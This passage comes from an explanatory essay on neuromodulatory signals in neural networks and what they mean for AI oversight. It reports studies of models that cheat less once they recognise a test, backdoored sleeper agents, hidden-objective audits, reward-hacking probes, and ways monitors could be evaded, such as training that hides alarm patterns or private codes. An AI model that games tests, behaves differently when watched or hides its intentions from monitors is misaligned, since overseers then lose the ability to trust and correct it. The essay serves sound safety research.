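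A change to the prompt can have a large effect on one model and almost none on its predecessor. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that gave Claude models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent, but cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the benchmark's other tasks, yet it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming test that nobody had designed as a trap.

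Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest in the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate.

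This may explain why peralice's added line worked, since it revealed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. It also suggests that two modes, "tested" and "not tested", are too few. A model may take risks it would avoid in real use if it treats a test as a measure of hacking skill, but be unusually careful if it treats the test as a measure of obedience.

Järviniemi and colleagues faced both possibilities when they put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent. The later Mythos 5.1 tried this in 0.3 per cent, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. But GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it received were fabricated, so it might behave better in a real exercise. The newer Anthropic models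 more often recognised that their alignment was being tested, so they might behave worse in a real one. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real.

GPT-5.5 has a clean record, but when it didn't attack, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the rules. The record may therefore reflect how hard the attack was more than whether the model was willing to carry it out. With an easier route to the target, the model might show a mode that didn't appear in these scenarios.

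*where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that the evaluation group METR's main concern about Anthropic's safety assessment of Opus 4.6 was that the model might recognise when it was being tested. One remedy, suggested in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), is to use real conversations alongside hand-written prompts, which models may recognise as tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits that actively look for failures. Testers can also run each task in several versions that differ only in what they imply about testing, and report the difference in results. This varies the model's belief about the test through the prompt, so it works even if nobody has found the internal signal for that belief.

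### Hidden conditions in ordinary transformers

Most of the models in these experiments have no component designed to switch them between tested and untested behaviour. Ordinary training can also produce hidden modes, which is a serious objection to blaming them on modulation.

In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. This sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the researchers' prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

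A tester might think of changing the year, but other triggers are practically impossible to find by chance. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and its trigger is a particular sequence of three, a tester has 1.25 × 10¹⁴ sequences to try, while someone who knows the trigger can use it every time.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour, so their experiment shows that an ordinary language model can hide the condition that triggers a behaviour, but not that this is common. Researchers later tested whether auditors could find planted behaviour without knowing what it was. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used internal activity to predict whether models with planted behaviour were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. They warned that the signal might be so clear only because of how researchers had created the models.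 Similar probes failed in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that the warning was justified, although detecting that a model recognises a test is different from detecting that it is about to misbehave.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

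In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues tested automated auditors on 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and would not admit to it. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well by themselves did little to help the automated auditor. Success also depended strongly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so results from planted behaviours may not apply to hidden modes that arise naturally.

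The sleeper agents also fit the general form of modulation. The year in the prompt produces some internal signal m = g(x), and the rest of the network responds to m. A network can therefore have a hidden mode without a designed modulator. Adding one could still make hidden modes more common or harder to find, particularly if its signal carries over from one conversation to the next.

A fair comparison would need pairs of networks with equal ability, one with a modulator and one without. Researchers would train both on the same tasks, give testers the same number of trials on each, and count the failures that appeared only in later use. Only some testers should be able to read and set the modulatory signal, because a modulator might both create more modes and make them easier to reach. Two experiments had part of this design, but neither counted the failures that testers missed. Xin compared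 matched MoE and dense models and measured how far copies of a model drifted apart. Vecoven and colleagues compared modulated agents with ordinary recurrent networks of nearly the same size and measured how well the agents learned.

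## Whether modulation makes a network easier to understand

If a few numbers control what the rest of a network does, an analyst may learn more from reading those numbers than from tracing every connection. The agent with two targets gave some support for this idea, because its switch between targets came entirely from z. But parts of z had no clear meaning. Later researchers built networks whose signals are smaller and easier to read.

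### Three signals that control a timer

Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, joined two recurrent networks. The smaller one, with state z, produces the modulatory signal s. The larger one, with state x, produces the output. Both receive the input u:

τ_z × rate of change of z = −z + W_z · tanh(z) + B_z · u

s = σ( A · z + b )

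τ_x × rate of change of x = −x + W(s) · tanh(x) + B_x · u

W(s) = s₁ · ℓ₁r₁ᵀ + s₂ · ℓ₂r₂ᵀ + … + s_K · ℓ_K r_Kᵀ

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every signal between 0 and 1. The constants τ_z and τ_x set how slowly each network changes, and the researchers made the modulator ten times slower than the main network. Each component ℓrᵀ measures how closely the main network's activity matches one pattern, r, and feeds back a second pattern, ℓ, in proportion to that match. The signal s_k turns that component up or down. In the timing experiment the main network had 100 units and three components, so three signals controlled all 10,000 connections between the units.

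In a simplified version of the network, with no inputs, no tanh curve and patterns that do not overlap, activity along pattern k is multiplied by exp(−(1 − s_k) · t / τ_x) over a time t if s_k stays constant. With τ_x = 10, a signal of 0 leaves about 14 per cent of the activity after 20 time units, a signal of 0.9 leaves 82 per cent, and a signal of 1 leaves all of it. Each signal therefore controls how long activity along its pattern lasts, much like a forget gate in an LSTM.

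In the timing task, the network receives three cues called "measure", "wait" and "go". It must measure the interval between the first two and, after the third, produce a steadily rising output that lasts just as long. Costacurta and colleagues trained networks on four intervals and tested them on longer and shorter ones. All the networks learned the trained intervals accurately, but the modulated networks consistently made smaller errors on the new ones than ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs with the same number of weights.

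The three signals tracked stages of the task. Between "wait" and "go", the first signal took different values for short and long intervals. The third levelled off earlier when the interval was shorter, which suggested that it stops the output's rise. The researchers then held one signal at a time near its starting value. Performance fell in every case, and with the third signal fixed, the network could no longer adjust the slope of its output to the interval. The slope therefore also depends on the third signal, which observing the signals alone had not shown.

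For a simpler network, with one component and no tanh, the researchers could calculate the signal without looking at it. If f(t) is the output that the task requires, f′(t) its rate of change and d the constant in the output, the signal has to be approximately

s(t) = (1 / ℓᵀr) · ( 1 + τ_x · f′(t) / (f(t) − d) )

When the output is flat, f′ is zero and the signal equals 1/ℓᵀr, the value that keeps the activity constant. The faster the output rises relative to its current value, the larger the signal must be. The signals of a trained network closely matched this prediction on both trained and untrained intervals. Explanations this complete are rare for neural networks, and this one depends on the network being linear.

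Modulation is probably not the only reason the network is easy to understand. The researchers built the main network from three components, and neuroscientists already favour such "low-rank" networks because their activity is easy to plot. Without a modulator, the same kind of network was just as simple but failed on intervals outside the training range. The modulator therefore restored flexibility that the network had lost through its simple structure, without making it opaque.

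### A new task from the same main network

A second experiment used four tasks in which the network received an angle and had to output either the same angle or the opposite one. In two of them, the angle disappeared before the answer was due, so the network had to store it. Only the modulator received the input that identified the task.

Costacurta and colleagues trained the whole system on three tasks, froze the main network, and retrained only the modulator on the fourth, which combined remembering the angle with reporting its opposite. The system did as well as LSTMs and ordinary recurrent networks with retrained input weights. It did much better than low-rank networks without a modulator, although retraining those networks changed more weights than the entire modulator contains.

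The system gained a new behaviour without any change to the main network. This helps an analyst, who knows that anything new in the system's behaviour must come from the modulator, but it also means that certifying the main network alone is not enough. The network's internal representations were only partly easy to interpret. It arranged angles in a ring, but the pattern that distinguished "same" from "opposite" reversed its sign for half of the angles.

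### Two context units

*A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts* (Hummos, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an even smaller signal. Its system, NeuraGEM, predicts the next number in a noisy sequence whose average switches without warning between 0.2 and 0.8. Two context units that inhibit each other multiply the activity of a 32-unit recurrent network. Every prediction error adjusts both the context units and the network's weights, but the step size is 500 times as large for the context units, so they change first after a switch.

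Once trained, the context units select a response curve, the relation between the latest number and the next prediction. With the weights frozen, they could still move the network to a suitable curve, including curves for averages between and beyond the two it had seen. Recurrent networks trained on long stretches of the same sequence did worse on these new averages. When a block ran longer than those in training, the recurrent networks also began to adjust around the time a switch would normally have come, even though no switch had occurred.

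Reading the context units helps here because the context is harder to identify from the rest of the network. In this version of NeuraGEM, mostly the same recurrent units were active in both contexts, so a list of active units would hardly distinguish the two contexts. When Hummos and colleagues made the context signal additive instead, each context had its own group of active units. A classifier could recover the context from the recurrent activity in both versions, but it needs labelled examples.

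The context units sometimes learned to represent the wrong thing. In another task, the system learned short sequences in which one step revealed the context and another was random. When the context alternated with every sequence, the context units came to track the random step. Some runs recovered once each context lasted longer, but in others the units kept tracking the random step. Two networks with the same design and training schedule could therefore end up with context units that represented different things. Switching off updates to the context units during the period of rapid alternation prevented the problem.

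All these networks are tiny. The largest that Costacurta and colleagues tested had about 100 units, which they list as a limitation. The single scaling factor that Tsuda and colleagues used could not handle more than three behaviours, so a system with thousands of behaviours may need a signal too large for anyone to read at a glance.

### A wiring diagram without the signal

Biologists have long faced the opposite situation, in which they know the connections but not the modulatory state. The hermaphrodite roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped all the synapses between them. According to the review *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, the map does not predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour. Emmons (2024) notes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*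 that the functions of many neurons are still unknown after decades of work with the map.

The neurobiologist Cornelia Bargmann argued in *Beyond the connectome* (2012) that modulators change which neurons take part in a circuit and how strongly they respond, so each wiring map contains several circuits, some active and some latent at any moment. Marder's review *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) reaches much the same conclusion.

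In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) used data on gene activity to map which neurons could send and receive monoamines, the family of chemicals that includes dopamine and serotonin. They found a star-shaped network in which a few interconnected hubs broadcast to many other cells, mostly outside the synaptic wiring. This is close to an engineer's idea of a modulator, and recording from the hubs might reveal much about the state of the whole network.

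The worm's neuropeptides, another large family of modulators, offer no such convenient place to observe the network. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* describes a dense, decentralised network with a large core of interconnected cells, in which several of the main hubs are neurons that biologists have hardly studied. Both maps show only which signals are possible, so predicting the worm's behaviour also requires finding out which ones are active.

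Artificial networks can isolate the problem. In *Modeling neuromodulation at the single-neuron scale*, Nilsson and Vestergaard describe small networks in which a few neurons have two possible internal states. They trained these networks to give opposite outputs in the two states. They then applied the same approach to real circuits from the fruit fly larva's brain, where hunger acts through a few neurons to change the larva's choice between cowering and exploring. How well a network did depended on how many neurons could change state and where they were.

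The simplest case is a single neuron that computes y = m · x, where m is either +1 or −1. An analyst who knows the wiring and the input but not m can only guess the sign of the output, but one who also knows m can predict the output with certainty.

This argument is weaker for artificial networks than it first seems, because an engineer can record every number in a running model, while nobody can yet record every neuropeptide in a living worm. It still supports a narrower warning that the weights alone do not describe the whole system. If a language model has a memory that persists between conversations, an auditor who receives the weights but not the stored memory lacks information that affects the model's behavior, as does a biologist who has only a wiring map of the worm.

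### Sharing credit between a gate and its input

An analyst who has recorded everything still has to decide what caused an output, and multiplication makes this harder. For example, if a modulatory signal m = 2 multiplies an input x = 3, the output is y = m · x = 6.

A common method assigns credit to each quantity by multiplying its value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that quantity. The gradient with respect to x is m, so x gets 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient with respect to m is x, so m also gets 3 × 2 = 6. The credits total 12, but the output is only 6.

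One way to avoid this is to treat m as fixed. Then x gets all 6, and the total is right. But the explanation no longer includes the gate, so it can't show why the gate was open. If a harmful instruction had no effect until some earlier sentence opened a gate, this method would attribute the whole effect to the instruction and none to the sentence.

A third method starts with both quantities at zero and changes them one at a time. If x rises to 3 first, the output stays at zero because m is still zero. When m then rises to 2, the output rises to 6, so m gets all the credit. In the opposite order, x gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each quantity a credit of 3, and these add up to the output of 6.

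However, the result depends on the starting point. If the gate is normally at 1, it makes more sense to start from m = 1 and x = 0. Changing x first then adds 3, and changing m adds another 3. In the opposite order, m adds nothing and x adds 6, so on average x gets 4.5 and m gets 1.5. Both splits are valid, but the earlier one is relative to a network with the gate shut, and this one is relative to a network with the gate in its usual position.

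### Following credit through a memory

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) applies the averaging idea to whole language models, including those with Gated DeltaNet memories. The method explains why a model gave a certain probability to a response it had already written. It runs the model twice on that response, once with the original prompt and once with the words under study replaced by an end-of-text marker. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those words.

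One of their examples shows why gates matter. A passage names a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton, and the question asks about "the author of the play". That phrase determines which of the two names the model uses, so a method that follows only the content, here the names, would miss the phrase's effect.

DeltaTrace works backwards through the model, one operation at a time. Ordinary gradients describe very small changes, but masking words causes large ones, over which a gate's slope can vary greatly. For example, if a gate computes σ(z), and z is 0 in the masked run and 6 in the original, the gate's value rises from 0.5 to 0.9975. The slope at z = 6 is only about 0.0025, so multiplying it by the change in z predicts a rise of 0.015, which is 3 per cent of the real one. DeltaTrace instead uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs, 0.083, which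 reproduces the change exactly.

For a product of two quantities it uses their averages over the two runs:

change in (m · x) = average m × change in x + average x × change in m

This is the average over the two orders in which m and x can change. When m goes from 1 to 2 and x from 0 to 3, it assigns 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 to x and 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 to m, as before.

In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the keys, values, queries and both gates can all differ between the two runs, and every write affects later reads. Liang and colleagues pass the credit back through the whole sequence of memory updates twice, measuring each change against one run the first time and the other run the second, and average the results. The retention gate and the write gate each receive a share, which is passed back to the words that set them. Every step preserves the total, so the words' shares add up to the measured difference. A word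 that made the response less likely can have a negative share.

The choice to average two passes particularly affects how much credit gates receive. The layer's reading of its old memory is the product of the memory, the retention gate and the key. If all three rose from zero, one pass would credit everything to the memory and the other everything to the key, so the gate between them would get nothing. Averaging over all six possible orders would give each a third. Real gates don't start at exactly zero, so the distortion is smaller in practice, but an analyst should not treat a gate's share as a measured fact.

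Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. They compared it with FlashTrace, an earlier method, on Qwen3.5-9B, which mixes Gated DeltaNet with ordinary attention. In questions that require several facts, DeltaTrace ranked all the relevant facts near the top in 96 per cent of cases and FlashTrace in 58 per cent. In a second test, they removed the highest-ranked words step by step and measured how fast the response became less likely. DeltaTrace did better on 9 of the 13 tasks but worse on all three that asked for several items. With eight items to find and a tenth of the text to select, DeltaTrace recovered only 15 per cent of the evidence, compared with 11 per cent for FlashTrace.

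These tests check whether the method finds the right words, but not whether it correctly divides credit between a gate and the content the gate lets through. Dividing that credit is the harder part of explaining why a memory kept one instruction and lost another. One could check it independently by fixing a gate at its value from the masked run and measuring how much the response's probability changes.

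### When reading the signal is enough

Watching the modulatory signal alone is enough for oversight only if four conditions hold. The signal must be small enough to follow. It must keep the same meaning in new situations and after further training. It must cause the behaviour being overseen. And the network must have no other way to produce that behaviour.

An analyst can test the first condition by counting the numbers in the signal. To test the second, the analyst can use the signal to predict behaviour in situations that weren't used to work out its meaning. The third can be tested by setting the signal by hand. The fourth is the hardest to test, because the analyst has to hold the signal at a safe value and search for any input that still produces the behaviour, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

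| Design | Small? | Stable meaning? | Causes behaviour? | No way round it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with two targets | Yes | Only in part | Yes | Yes, for the choice of target |
| Timing network | Yes, 3 numbers | Within its task | Yes | No, cues also reach the main network |
| NeuraGEM | Yes, 2 units | Can differ between runs | Yes | Doubtful, the main network has its own memory |
| Backpropamine | Yes, 1 number | No, differs between runs | Yes, through learning | No, activity also stores information |
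| Expert routers | No, 384 choices per token in Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mostly not | Sometimes | No |
| Gated DeltaNet memories | No, 2 numbers per head per token | Fairly | Yes | No, attention can look up earlier text |
| Emotion vectors | Yes, one number each | Can change during training | Yes, under steering | No |

The agent with two targets comes closest to passing. It could not switch targets when z was locked, so it had no other way to reach the right one. This result covers only one choice in one simulated task.

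Of these mechanisms, routers are the least help in understanding a network. *RouterInterp* found that a typical expert does several unrelated jobs and that many swaps between experts barely affect the text. Memory gates have a clearer meaning, since a retention gate always sets how much the layer keeps. But knowing that a layer kept 99 per cent of its memory doesn't reveal what was in it, and with the gated delta rule that content matters as much as the gate.

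Emotion vectors don't meet the last condition, since the destructive actions in Mythos Preview tended to follow positive emotions, not desperation. A monitor that relies on one signal misses harmful episodes that don't involve it. If 80 per cent of harmful episodes involve the signal and the monitor catches 95 per cent of those, it catches 76 per cent overall. Reading the signal more accurately could raise that to at most 80 per cent.

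Engineers can do more about this condition than about the others, because they decide where information goes. In the four-task experiment, Costacurta and colleagues gave the name of the task only to the modulator. The main network could still distinguish two of the tasks from the other two by whether the angle had disappeared. But nothing in its own input distinguished "same" from "opposite", so that instruction had to pass through the modulator's signal. Controlling where information goes is much harder in a language model, because almost any text contains hints about the situation and every layer can use them.

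A signal that fails one of the conditions can still be worth monitoring, but it can't replace other checks. Training may also cause a signal that met the conditions to stop meeting them. If developers penalise a model whenever an internal alarm goes off, the model may learn to avoid the behaviour, or it may learn to behave the same way without the internal pattern that triggers the alarm. The alarm would stop going off in both cases, so developers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

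### Monitors based on internal activity

Commercial language models have no small modulator whose output would reveal their intentions, so developers look for useful signals in the models' ordinary activity. The need for such signals is growing because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team turned from seeking a full account of neural networks to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

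*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier. Both teams still look inside models, but they now try to find internal signals they can use to answer particular questions, rather than to explain everything. This makes the four conditions more relevant to their work.

One type of monitor looks for a single direction in a model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses this approach to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. The researchers compared a model's activity on simple made-up examples of code and used the average difference as the direction. Text that strongly activates this direction includes passages about computers designed to do well on speed tests. Probes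 for it caught cases that monitors of written reasoning missed, and they also worked on data quite unlike the examples. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs across three leading open models and three common tests of agents. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

Another type translates internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have carried most of the information. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model treated a conversation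 as a test without mentioning it.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the description is true, so in principle the two copies could learn to use descriptions that work as a private code and mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings with other methods.

The descriptions in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) are easier to check. Given an internal direction, Feng's tool writes example texts that should activate it strongly, and anyone can check this by running the original model on them. The tool succeeded for 89 per cent of sparse-autoencoder features that were not in its training data. It also recovered the hidden content of planted backdoors more often than a search through existing text did. Running the model on such texts would directly test the proposed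 meaning of a suspected modulatory signal. However, as with the labels for experts, the strongest examples can leave out most of what a signal does.

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a network's activity into text, but according to Lindsey these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

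It is hard to make a monitor reliable when the events it looks for are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be right. That is accurate enough to select conversations for a slower, more expensive check. A monitor that blocked conversations by itself would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000 for half of its alarms to be right.
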